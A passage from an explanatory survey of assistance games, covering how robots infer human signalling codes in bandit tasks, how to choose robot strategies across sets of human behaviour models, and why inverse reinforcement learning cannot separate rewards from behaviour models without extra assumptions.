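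The direction of the code isn't certain either. In *Deliberately making miskates*, Zhang, Huynh and Dyson (2023) had people play simple guessing games against computer opponents. Against one opponent, the winning strategy was to stay after a win and shift after a loss, and against another it was the reverse. In the first experiment, participants stayed after 80% of wins against the first opponent and 37% against the second.

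Zhang and colleagues measured how closely each person's use of a rule tracked their success, and found no evidence that people use win-stay-lose-shift more consistently than its reverse. Participants did win more often when win-stay-lose-shift was the right strategy (65.7% of rounds) than when its reverse was (60.1%), but they can reverse the code when they have a reason to.

In a sample of 851 people, *Examining neuroanatomical correlates of win-stay, lose-shift behaviour* found a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Participants repeated their choice after 53.65% of wins and 56.03% of losses. A robot that ranked arms by how often such a person stayed would tend, very slowly, to favour the worse arm. These figures are averages over people who differed widely, so R might do better to estimate each person's habits separately, but it can't learn from choices alone whether someone stays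 more often after wins or after losses. In all three studies, people made their own choices without a robot, so the results don't show how they would signal to one.

### Making the human's choices count

In the standard assistive bandit, H's suggestion earns nothing unless R follows it, so H has no immediate reason to prefer one code to its reverse. H does have such a reason in Chan and colleagues' two variants, turn-taking play and pre-emptive play (in which R decides when to let H pull an arm), because any choice of H's that R sees also takes effect.

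In this example, H and R take turns pulling arms A and B, which again give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3. R has settled on the arm it believes is better and pulls it on each of its turns. H then stays or shifts depending on the reward from R's last pull. The table shows the team's average reward per round.

| H's code | R reads it correctly | R reads it backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.75 | 0.475 |
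| Win-shift-lose-stay | 0.60 | 0.375 |

In the standard game, the players would earn 0.8 with either code when R reads it correctly and 0.3 when R doesn't. Turn-taking makes win-stay-lose-shift the better code, because H usually stays on a good arm and leaves a bad one. This gives both players a reason to expect that code. Turn-taking also limits the damage from a misreading, since H pulls the better arm on some turns whatever R believes.

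With this code, the team can no longer reach 0.8, because H leaves the better arm after every failure. This lowers the team's reward by 0.05 a round forever, even when R reads win-stay-lose-shift correctly. H would do better to stop signalling once R has found the better arm and pull only that arm, but R would then need to know that H's choices were no longer reports. R also learns more slowly, because H reports only on R's pulls, and R never learns the rewards from H's own pulls.

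Pre-emptive play lets R control this loss. Each time R hands over after pulling A, a win-stay-lose-shift human earns 0.7 on average, whereas R would have earned 0.8 by pulling A again, so each report loses 0.1 in expected reward. With the reverse code, it would lose 0.4. R can ask for reports less and less often as it becomes surer which arm is better, so the average loss per round can fall to zero.

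In simulations of both variants, robots with the right model reduced regret for the ε-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift and upper-credible-limit learners. In almost every case, a learner did worse with a robot that mistook them for an expert than with no robot. The win-stay-lose-shift human became a somewhat less useful partner, which is consistent with the calculation above.

These variants protect the team only if H responds to the incentive. A person who uses the reverse code out of habit will still lead R to the worse arm.

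### Agreeing on a code without discussing it

Two players who meet for the first time face a more general version of this problem. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) considers agents who train separately and then have to cooperate immediately. If several conventions work equally well, each agent may have learned a different one. The paper proposes training an agent with partners for whom the game's interchangeable parts are randomly relabelled. A convention that depends on the labels then fails in training, so the agent learns to avoid it.

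In a bandit, this would rule out the code in which arm 0 stands for a reward of 0 and arm 1 for a reward of 1, because that code stops working if someone renumbers the arms. Win-stay-lose-shift and its reverse would still be allowed, because they depend only on whether H repeats the last arm.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) similarly argues that such methods in general eliminate arbitrary conventions without determining what the players should coordinate on. It proposes giving the players an additional signal from the situation, namely what they are both attending to.

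Immediate reward can serve the same purpose. Someone playing alone has a reason to stay after a win, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that in some games both players can derive a code from what each action would mean if H were acting alone.

An engineer can often label the signals. Few people, for example, would press a thumbs-up button to signal a low reward. But people judge what they can see at the time, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that this kind of feedback tends to miss the later effects of a decision.

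The person can also adapt to the machine. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) trained an interface to turn a user's raw signals into actions without knowing the user's task or receiving any reward. They assumed that people give less noisy commands when an interface is intuitive, so they scored each version by the mutual information between the user's commands and the changes that followed. Training started from a random interface and took less than 30 minutes with a person.

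Mutual information is the same for a code and its reverse. If every "left" command moved a cursor right and the user allowed for it, the score would not change. This doesn't matter for the cursor, since a user who has adapted can still reach the target. In the assistive bandit, H might notice that R keeps choosing the worse arm and reverse the signals. The simulated humans follow fixed rules and never do this, so the simulations do not show how often real people would adjust their signals for a robot that misreads them.

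### Learning a code from rewards

R can correct its misreadings if it sees the rewards. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove how well a team can do in that case. In each round of their game, H acts on the current preference θ, R replies without seeing θ, and both see the reward. The shared code consists of H's policy, which assigns an action to each preference, and R's policy, which assigns a reply to each of H's actions.

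The guarantees compare the team with only 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed code would have earned, because finding the best code can be as hard as the maximum coverage problem. The goal in that problem is to pick k of many overlapping sets so that together they cover as many elements as possible.

Suppose H has two signals that affect reward only through R's reply, and there are six equally common preferences. R has three replies. The first satisfies preferences 1, 2 and 3, the second satisfies 4, 5 and 6, and the third satisfies 2, 3, 4 and 5. R can attach only one reply to each signal, so the players have to choose two of the three. The first two replies satisfy all six preferences. A greedy method starts with the third reply because it satisfies four preferences, but adding either of the others then satisfies only one more, for a total of five.

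With k signals, each greedy choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best code. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains. This is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, so the greedy choices close at least 63% of the gap. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues achieve the same 63% by solving a smoother version of the problem and then rounding the answer to an actual dictionary.

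An efficient algorithm that guaranteed more could also solve maximum coverage better than complexity theorists believe is possible. This limit matters mainly in large games. With four signals and four replies, there are only 4⁴ = 256 dictionaries, so a computer can check them all.

The players need to find a good code and both use it. In this solution, H runs a planning algorithm that computes policies for both players, then follows the human's policy. R cannot see the plan, so it keeps a separate learning algorithm for each of H's actions and learns by trial and error which reply earns the most reward.

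A lemma in the paper splits the team's regret mainly into the regret H's planner would have if it controlled both players and the loss incurred while R adapts each time the planner changes its plan. H therefore needs to change the code rarely, and R needs to learn quickly after each change.

The lemma also explains the T^(3/4) rate mentioned earlier. Ignoring constants and logarithms, H's planner changes the code about √T times in T rounds. R's loss from catching up grows like √(T × number of changes), which is √(T × √T) = T^(3/4).

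The players can reach the faster √T rate if they agree before the game on a random string of actions and a way to spell out dictionaries. When H's planner changes the code, H plays the string as an alert and then spells out R's new dictionary, so R doesn't have to learn it by trial and error. The string is long enough that H will play it by accident with probability at most 1/T. Nobody knows whether a team could reach the √T rate without this agreement.

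These rates describe very long games. With four actions for each player and a million rounds, one announcement takes 24 rounds: 20 for the alert and 4 for the dictionary. The proof allows for √(16T) × ln T changes on average, or about 55,000, so the announcements could need more rounds than the game has. At 100 million rounds, they could still take up 23% of the game. The real number of changes may be much smaller, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for someone who will use a robot a few thousand times.

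### Why seeing the reward matters

The result does not solve the decoding problem in the assistive bandit, where R never sees a reward. If R did see the rewards there, it could run a bandit strategy by itself and would not need H. In the game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, R sees rewards but still needs H, because the preference can change every round and only H sees the current one. If R misinterprets one of H's actions, it can tell from the low reward that something is wrong.

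An assistive bandit meets the requirement that preferences be fixed before play begins, because the arms' average rewards never change. The assumption about H is harder to satisfy, since H has to know the reward for every combination of preference, action and reply, run the planner, and keep to its policy even when another action looks better at the time. R's algorithm needs as input only R's possible replies and the rewards R receives. This division of work is awkward because an engineer can program R but not H.

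However, R's half of the solution does not depend on the planner. If a person has steady habits, R's algorithm learns the best reply to each of their actions, and its average regret against the best dictionary for those habits tends to zero. The reward the team can achieve then depends on how well the habits distinguish one preference from another. If a person does the same thing whatever they want, R will learn only the single reply that works best on average.

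## The view that the robot should prepare for many kinds of human

An engineer can write down a set of human behaviour models, rather than committing to one, and look for a single robot strategy that does acceptably with all of them. The definition of "acceptably" can determine whether the robot should help at all.

### Three ways to choose a robot

Let U(r, h) be the expected reward of a team made up of robot r and human h. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, study agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. They use the average and the worst case, which came up earlier, and a third criterion, worst-case regret. More exactly:

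- Average: Σ p(h) · U(r, h), where p(h) is the prior probability of meeting human h. Higher is better.
- Worst case: the lowest U(r, h) for any human in the set. Higher is better.
- Worst-case regret: the largest value of U*(h) − U(r, h) for any human in the set, where U*(h) is the most that any robot could earn with that human. Lower is better.

Regret here compares robots instead of arms. It is the reward a person loses by not getting the robot that suits them best.

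Villin and colleagues illustrate the difference with three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. This isn't an assistance game, since the players' rewards differ. Against nine hand-written partners, a strategy trained for the best worst case mostly defects. It always earns at least 3, but with one partner it earns 9 less than it could have. A strategy trained for the smallest regret never earns more than 3.79 less than it could have, though it can earn as little as 2.26. A strategy trained for the best average has the highest average of the three, 8.54, but also the lowest minimum, 2.00.

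The worst-case criterion also cannot rank robots if one person in the set will get nothing whatever R does, because every robot then has the same worst case. Such a person does not affect a comparison by regret, because no robot could have done better with them.

### Six kinds of human and seven options

Chan and colleagues paired six robots with six simulated humans in an experiment that shows how the criteria apply to assistance. The table gives the change in total reward over 50 rounds, compared with the same human playing alone.

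| Robot | ε-greedy human | Win-stay-lose-shift human | Thompson-sampling human | Upper-credible-limit human | Gittins-index human | ε-optimal human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot for ε-greedy | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 1.76 | −1.09 | 0.24 |
| Robot for win-stay-lose-shift | −0.60 | 3.75 | 0.66 | −1.19 | −0.28 | 1.17 |
| Robot for Thompson sampling | −2.18 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.51 | −0.77 | 1.24 |
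| Robot for upper credible limit | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 2.43 | −0.85 | 1.28 |
| Robot for Gittins index | −0.11 | −2.21 | −1.53 | 0.74 | −0.71 | −3.09 |
| Robot for ε-optimal | −3.95 | −1.97 | −0.19 | 1.28 | −1.50 | 1.46 |

There is also a seventh option, which is not to intervene. In the assistive bandit, that means pulling whatever arm H suggests, for a change of 0 with every human. With equal weight on the six humans, the options score as follows:

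| Option | Average | Worst case | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot for ε-greedy | 0.72 | −1.09 | 2.81 |
| Robot for win-stay-lose-shift | 0.59 | −1.19 | 3.70 |
| Robot for Thompson sampling | 0.37 | −2.18 | 4.31 |
| Robot for upper credible limit | 0.20 | −2.20 | 4.33 |
| Robot for Gittins index | −1.15 | −3.09 | 5.96 |
| Robot for ε-optimal | −0.81 | −3.95 | 6.08 |
| No help | 0 | 0 | 3.75 |

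The robot designed for ε-greedy humans has the best average and the smallest worst-case regret. Its regret is highest with the win-stay-lose-shift human, who gains 0.94 from it but could have gained 3.75 from another robot. If the criterion is worst-case gain instead of worst-case regret, the best option is not to help.

Whether helping is worthwhile on average depends on the prior over kinds of human. The robot for ε-greedy humans harms only the Gittins-index learner, who loses 1.09, while the other five kinds gain 1.08 on average. If those five are equally common, this robot is better on average than no help as long as fewer than about half of all people are Gittins-index learners.

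The worst-case criterion rules out helping because all six robots harm the Gittins-index learner, a near-ideal player with little to gain from help. Without that learner in the set, the robot for ε-greedy humans would benefit every other human by at least 0.24, so the criterion would favour it.

The answer also changes if "worst case" means the lowest total reward instead of the greatest harm from helping. Without help, the win-stay-lose-shift human earns about 7.3 less than someone who always pulls the best arm. The Gittins-index learner earns only about 4.3 less, even when harmed by the robot for ε-greedy humans. That robot benefits everyone else, so it raises the lowest total reward. It is therefore better than no help under a rule that protects the worst-off person, even though a rule against harming anyone would forbid it.

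Regret includes missed help as well as harm. Doing nothing has a regret of 3.75, because the win-stay-lose-shift human misses out on that much benefit. By this criterion, R should help if the most harm it could do to any human is less than the most benefit any human would miss if R did nothing.

R can reduce its expected regret further by choosing its policy at random before each game. If it uses the policy for ε-greedy humans with probability 0.64 and the policy for win-stay-lose-shift humans otherwise, its expected regret is at most 1.81 with any of the six humans, and its average gain is still 0.67. In a single game, though, a person may get the wrong policy.

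If R could recognise the human at once and choose the best of the seven options, the average gain would be 1.75 instead of 0.72. A robot that plans for several kinds of human can try to make up some of that difference by updating its beliefs during the game, as far as it can tell the kinds apart from the human's behaviour.

### Planning for a human of unknown type

*Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes such a robot, in which the type of human is part of the hidden state. Each type is represented as a finite-state controller, a set of nodes with rules for moving between them after each action and observation. Each node has its own probabilities for H's next action.

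The robot's planning problem then takes three steps to set up:

1. Put the controllers for all the types side by side, with no links between them.
2. Choose H's starting node at random, according to the prior over types. H then stays in that controller for the whole game, so a belief about H's node is also a belief about H's type.
3. Solve the resulting POMDP, in which the state includes H's node as well as the state of the world.

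The solution is a best response to the whole mixture. It maximises the average under the prior and gives no guarantee about the worst case, although the title calls the planning robust.

To write the controllers, You and colleagues had to predict how a person would work with a robot that did not exist yet. They first calculated the value of every pair of actions as if H controlled both players. They then gave each pair a probability proportional to exp(value ÷ T) and used only H's action from the pair. The temperature T is the inverse of β in the Boltzmann rule, so H makes more mistakes when T is higher.

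They tested the robots in a simulated workshop of 12 squares with two broken devices. To repair one, H had to fetch a part and then work on the device at the same time as R. R did not know whether H preferred to start on the left or the right. The table shows how often each robot completed the task with the largest controllers tested for each temperature.

| What the robot planned for | Simulated humans | Real people |
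|---|---|---|
| A partner who follows a jointly computed plan | 0% | not tested |
| Two exact human policies, one per preference | 3% | not tested |
| Both preferences, only optimal actions (T = 0) | 14% | 16% |
| Both preferences, some mistakes (T = 0.3) | 79% | 81% |
| Both preferences, more mistakes (T = 0.5) | 87% | 75% |

The simulated humans came from the T = 0.5 model, which gave the last robot an advantage. The ten real participants are a better test because they did things nobody had scripted. For example, they often forgot to fetch a part and had to go back for it. The T = 0 robot had no plan for this and got stuck, while the other two usually recovered. None of the participants chose the T = 0 robot when asked which one they felt comfortable with.

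This is good evidence that the robot should allow for mistakes, but weaker evidence that it should allow for several goals, because all three robots tested with people expected both preferences. Each participant played eight games with each robot, so the gap between 81% and 75% is about five games out of 80, too few to show which temperature suits people better. The method also takes a lot of computation. Planning for a world of 12 squares took under two minutes at T = 0 and nearly two hours at T = 0.5.

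### Robots trained with copies of themselves

To avoid modelling people, an engineer could train a robot with copies of itself. This method, called self-play, had produced programs that could beat experts at Go. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, showed why it works less well for cooperation. A partner's unexpected mistake hurts both players, whereas an opponent's unexpected mistake in a competitive game helps the program. In one example, a program chooses a branch that could earn the team 8, but its partner fails to make the matching move and they get 1.

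They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and deliver onion soup. Both players knew the reward, so the only difficulty was coordination. For each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained one robot to work with this network and others to work only with programs like themselves.

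The self-play robots did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a second model of human play, trained on separate recordings. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited beside it while their partner filled the bottom one. The researchers also recruited 60 people online, and the robot trained with an imitation of people earned significantly more with them than the self-play robots did. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the self-play robots' habits.

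The imitation was crude, and the researchers had to add a rule to free it when it got stuck, but it was still more useful than an exact model of the wrong partner. Carroll and colleagues suggested training with many human models, which need not each be accurate as long as together they cover the range of human behaviour.

### Choosing a human model for a building assistant

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models for *AssistanceZero*, the Minecraft assistant. In their game, H sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, while R sees only the blocks already in place. The team gains 1 point for each correct block change and loses 1 for each wrong one.

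Two of the models learned to build by trial and error, with no human data. One used the PPO algorithm with settings that approximate Boltzmann rationality, and the other used AlphaZero, which searches through possible future moves. Three more learned to imitate humans from recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of which included an experienced player as assistant. The last three combined imitation with search to find moves that earn reward, but favoured those a person would likely make.

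The table compares the two trial-and-error models with the versions of the other models that used all 18 recordings. The error measures how badly a model predicted the moves of people building alone.

| Builder | Prediction error | Share of house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Trial and error (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% |
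| Real people | – | 80% |

The trial-and-error models build far too quickly and predict people badly. Pure imitation predicts people best, but its small errors accumulate, so it builds only half as much as people do. Adding search to imitation corrects the speed and makes the predictions only slightly worse.

Laidlaw's team trained an assistant for each model and tested it with all eight, much as Chan and colleagues had done for the bandit. Assistants trained with human models that combined imitation and search did best overall, and those trained with PPO or AlphaZero models did worst. The team chose the combined model that used all the recordings. Although H responds only to the current state and the goal in their formal game, the imitation network also uses earlier moves. A single network can therefore represent players of different skill by continuing in the style in which a game began.

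The assistant predicts both the finished house and H's next move, and uses these predictions to search for its best action. Laidlaw's team first tried training an assistant with PPO alone, using one of the imitation models as H. Early in training, that assistant's guesses about the house were mostly wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. *AssistanceZero* built 27% of the house when paired with the same imitation model.

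The earlier finding that real players needed fewer actions with the assistant than alone comes from a study of 16 people. After a practice round, each person built a house under each of four conditions, in varying order. They rated the helpfulness of *AssistanceZero* at 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate human helpers. Participants liked that *AssistanceZero* learned from corrections. For example, it removed several wrong blocks after they had removed one or two.

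The study shows that an assistance game can produce a useful helper in a large task, but not how much the choice of human model contributed, because real people never tried the assistants trained with the other seven models.

### Assistants trained on simulated users

Developers face the same choice when they train a language-model assistant to hold a conversation. Real users are expensive, so another language model often plays the user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. Each simulated user had a goal hidden from the assistant, and other language models that knew the goal scored the conversation.

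The researchers trained copies of one small assistant with four simulated users. Three were language models told to play a user: one plain version, one that opened with a real user's message, and one that also received a random personality, such as an impatient one. The fourth was trained on a large collection of real conversations. The researchers then tested every copy with all four users and with a fifth, trained on later conversations.

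The assistant trained with the learned user scored highest with all five users, so it also had the best average score, the best worst-case score and the lowest regret. With the plain role-player, it scored 88.7 out of 100, and the assistant trained for that role-player scored 88.5. With the learned user, they scored 82.5 and 72.9 respectively. Random personalities only narrowed this gap. Using a larger learned model brought a significant improvement, but using a larger role-playing model did not.

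In one study, 283 people did writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the learned user to the original, untrained one in 58% of comparisons. The assistant trained with the plain role-player won only 51%, no better than chance.

The second figure shows how worst-case reasoning can mislead. All five simulated users had rated the role-player's assistant at least 11 points above the original, so anyone who treated those five as the full set of possible users would have concluded that the training was certain to help. But human users noticed no difference. Part of the discrepancy may come from the scoring, since language models judged the simulated conversations and people judged their own.

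*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) explicitly treats a conversation as an assistance game and plans against a fixed model of the user. Its simulated users follow a different model, which makes its tests harder than ones in which users behave exactly as the robot expects. Evidence from real users is often limited. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that UserRL, an earlier project on training with simulated users, included a preliminary study of only five people.

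Another way to add variety is to randomise the parameters of one model. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a coach that teaches people to fly racing drones. The simulated learners follow a Boltzmann rule whose β rises with skill, and each success or failure may change that skill. The chances of improving or getting worse vary between training episodes, so the coach trains with many kinds of learner. It must estimate a real learner's skill from how they fly.

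In a study with 33 people, 40 minutes of training with this coach reduced lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods. The three methods differed in several ways, so the result does not show how much the varied learners contributed. Coaching also does not fit Wang and colleagues' definition of an assistance game, because the learner wants to fly well now, while the coach wants the learner to fly well alone later.

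### People outside the set

The main objection to this approach is that its guarantees cover only the humans in the set. You and colleagues themselves caution that real people may behave differently from their models. Even a large set can leave out something important, such as people with different goals. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a robot had trained for Overcooked with a varied pool of partners, all of whom tried to maximise the game's official reward. When it met a player who preferred to cook with tomatoes, it added onions and ruined the soup.

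One reply is that a person who behaves almost like someone in the set should get almost the same result. Villin and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose that in every state, a new partner's action probabilities differ from those of some partner in the set by less than ε, adding up the differences over all actions. Over T rounds with rewards of at most ρ, the team's expected reward then changes by less than

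ε · T² · ρ ÷ 2

The corresponding limit for regret is twice as large. The guarantee holds, but it is very weak in long games. In a game of 50 rounds with rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives 1,250ε, while the team can earn at most 50. The bound is therefore useful only if ε is below 0.04, which means that the new partner shifts less than 2% of their probability from some actions to others, and few people will match a model that closely.

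Results can be much better than the bound. In the prisoner's dilemma, Villin and colleagues tested 512 new partners with ε = 0.5. For that value, the formula allows a loss of 11.25, which is more than the guaranteed reward of 3. The strategy trained for the worst case still earned at least 3 with every partner.

The researchers also trained agents for a cooking game with ten artificial partners, then tested them with ten new ones. The agent trained for the worst case averaged 196 with the new partners, with a minimum of 66. An agent trained on an equal mix of partners averaged 151, with a minimum of 34, and a self-play agent averaged 117, with a minimum of 7. The worst-case agent kept its advantage, but its minimum was well below the 225 it had reached with its training partners. The new partners also came from the same training recipe as the old ones, and a real person could differ from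 the training partners much more.

A different reply is to search for the missing partners. *ROTATE* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly generates partners with whom the robot has high regret, then trains the robot to do better with them. This is more systematic than relying on an engineer to think of every case. But the method is limited to competent partners, so the robot may still be unprepared for a person's mistakes.

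Adding more humans to the set can make H's behaviour less informative. As the example of the misread code showed, H's choices may not reveal whether H uses win-stay-lose-shift or its reverse. A robot that gives both codes equal weight may then do no better than choosing at random, while one that planned only for win-stay-lose-shift would find the better arm with anyone who used that code. For the robot to learn anything from H, an engineer has to leave some possible humans out of the set, or at least treat them as unlikely, and data about how people behave is the best guide to which ones.

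## Whether behaviour can reveal the reward when the model is uncertain

Data about how people behave can guide an engineer's choice of behaviour model, but they don't show why people acted as they did. Anyone who tries to learn the model and the reward together must infer both from the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observation can separate the two.

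### Three reasons to make coffee

Suppose H makes coffee every morning. R could explain this in at least three ways:

- H prefers coffee and picks the better drink.
- H prefers tea and picks the worse drink.
- H has no preference and makes coffee regardless.

R should serve coffee if the first explanation is right and tea if the second is. All three explanations would fit another thousand mornings of coffee equally well.

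The same problem arises in any task. Let r be the reward function, π H's policy, and p a behaviour model, which turns a reward function into a policy. The pair (p, r) explains H's behaviour if p(r) = π. Three such pairs always exist:

| Behaviour model p | Reward function r |
|---|---|
| Rational: take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever H does in each state, 0 for anything else |
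| Anti-rational: take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever H does in each state, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent: follow π whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

If a reward r and a behaviour model together explain H's behaviour, then −r and a model that responds to rewards in the opposite way predict exactly the same actions, because the two reversals cancel out. Watching H in more environments resolves some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but not this one, because a person who always picks the worst option under −r acts the same in every environment as one who always picks the best option under r.

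This ambiguity can lead to large losses. Suppose each drink is worth between −1 and 1 to H, so the worst possible loss is 2. If R serves coffee with probability x, it loses 2x on average when coffee is worth −1 and tea 1, and 2(1 − x) when the values are reversed. At least one of these losses is 1 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, in general, R cannot guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible one without assumptions about H's rationality. In the coffee example, R could guarantee an average loss of at most 1 by tossing a coin, without watching H at all.

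### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any program that produces a correct pair (p, r) can also produce π, with a little extra code to apply p to r. So no correct pair can be much simpler than π itself.
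2. A little extra code also turns π into any of the three pairs in the table.
3. The three pairs are therefore almost as simple as any correct pair can be.

Reversing a pair also takes very little code, so each pair is about as simple as its reverse. The argument assumes a programming language in which these operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the three in the table. They point out that human biases vary in detailed ways. For example, an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

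The conjecture may be wrong, because if people do plan in pursuit of rewards, the shortest program for their behaviour may be one that computes it from the true pair. The true pair would then be about as simple as the other three. Simplicity still could not distinguish the true reward function from its negative, because the result about mirror images does not depend on the conjecture. That result is also the more worrying one, since a robot that maximises −r does as much harm as it can.

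### Extra assumptions and known tasks

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that R needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting sensibly. People must share some of these assumptions, because their judgements of each other's wants and mistakes often agree.

If R makes the modest assumption that H usually picks the better drink, it can rule out the second explanation for the coffee. The third remains possible, but R loses nothing by serving coffee to someone who has no preference.

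R could also watch H do a task with a known reward. If H can earn money by collecting red tokens and does so, then H is not picking the worst option in that task, assuming H wants the money. But R can apply this to coffee only by also assuming that H behaves similarly in both settings, which watching H collect tokens cannot confirm.

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried both approaches. They trained a behaviour model on tasks with known rewards, and they also tried starting from a roughly rational model and adjusting it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that they had significant practical difficulties. So assuming known rewards on some tasks, or roughly rational behaviour, makes the problem solvable in principle, but learning an accurate model is still hard.

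It may also help to look at how H reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only four tens could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, and two exactly opposite rewards could explain why. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his manner that he has the tens.

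If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The engineer would need to know what each variable stands for, and the equivalent is much harder to establish for a human brain. R could instead watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, but it would still have to assume that she is trying to get what she wants.

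### How wrong the model may be

Suppose an engineer has made such assumptions and chosen a behaviour model. The model will not be exactly right, so it matters how much error R can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define this precisely. Let f be the behaviour model that R assumes, g the one H actually follows, and r* the true reward function. With unlimited data, R learns H's policy g(r*) exactly. It then settles on a reward function r′ that would explain this policy under its own model, so that

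f(r′) = g(r*)

The model f is robust to g if r′ is always equivalent to r*. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that g never produces a policy that f rules out, and that R would infer a reward function equivalent to r* if H did follow f.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker standard requires r′ and r* to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The table shows when each common model meets these standards.

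| Model R assumes | Same optimal policies if | Same ranking of all policies if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | H is exactly optimal and sometimes takes every optimal action | Never |
| Boltzmann-rational | H takes every action sometimes, and the best ones most often | H is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum-entropy | No simple condition | H is maximum-entropy, with any weight on randomness |

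Under the optimality model, R assumes that everything H does is optimal, so it mistakes any regular error for a preference. The Boltzmann model is much more robust to error. With it, R converts the frequency of each action into a value, and the most frequent action gets the highest value. R therefore finds the best action for any human who takes that action most often, including an ε-optimal human.

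A robot with the wrong behaviour model may identify H's best action but misjudge the values of the others. Suppose coffee is worth 1 to H, tea 0.9 and water 0, and H is ε-optimal with ε = 0.1. H takes coffee 93.3% of the time and each of the others 3.3%. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 concludes that coffee is worth about 3.3 more than tea, and that tea and water are equally good. It correctly serves coffee when there is some, but has no reason to choose tea over water when the coffee runs out.

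The maximum-entropy model assumes that H maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. For a single choice, this is the same as Boltzmann rationality. Over several steps, H favours actions that leave many options open. Suppose one cupboard contains a single drink worth 1, and another contains ten drinks worth 0.9 each. If the bonus has a weight of 1, H opens the second cupboard 90% of the time. A robot that expected H to be Boltzmann-rational would wrongly conclude that the second cupboard held the best drink.

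### Small errors with large effects

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor γ, because very different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour at one value of γ but not at another.

Suppose we assign a number Φ(s) to each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is H's discount factor. Along any path, the discounted additions sum to a constant that depends only on where H starts. They do not affect H's behaviour, so R cannot tell whether they are part of H's reward. But if R uses a different discount factor γ′, each visit to s after the start adds (γ − γ′)Φ(s), before discounting. With γ = 0.90, γ′ = 0.91 and Φ(s) = 1,000, each such visit adds −10, which would outweigh ordinary rewards of about 1.

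A similar problem arises if R is slightly wrong about the effects of actions. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, and H's reward function adds 1,000 to one and subtracts 1,000 from the other. These changes cancel out for H. If R assigns the first outcome a probability of 0.51, they add 20 to the expected reward R calculates for the action.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large errors in the inferred reward can be. It uses a distance between reward functions that is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. Any error in the discount factor or the transition rule, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true reward.

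This result concerns the worst case over all possible reward functions. An engineer could rule out the extreme ones in the examples above, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid the problem, but it is difficult to do this without excluding the true reward function.

They also prove that no behaviour model that responds continuously to rewards, as the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models do, is robust to small errors in H's predicted action probabilities. Suppose one drink is worth 0.01 and another 0. At β = 1, H picks the first drink 50.25% of the time, and would pick it 49.75% of the time if the values were reversed. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse R's ranking of the drinks, which puts the inferred reward at the maximum distance of 1 from the true reward.

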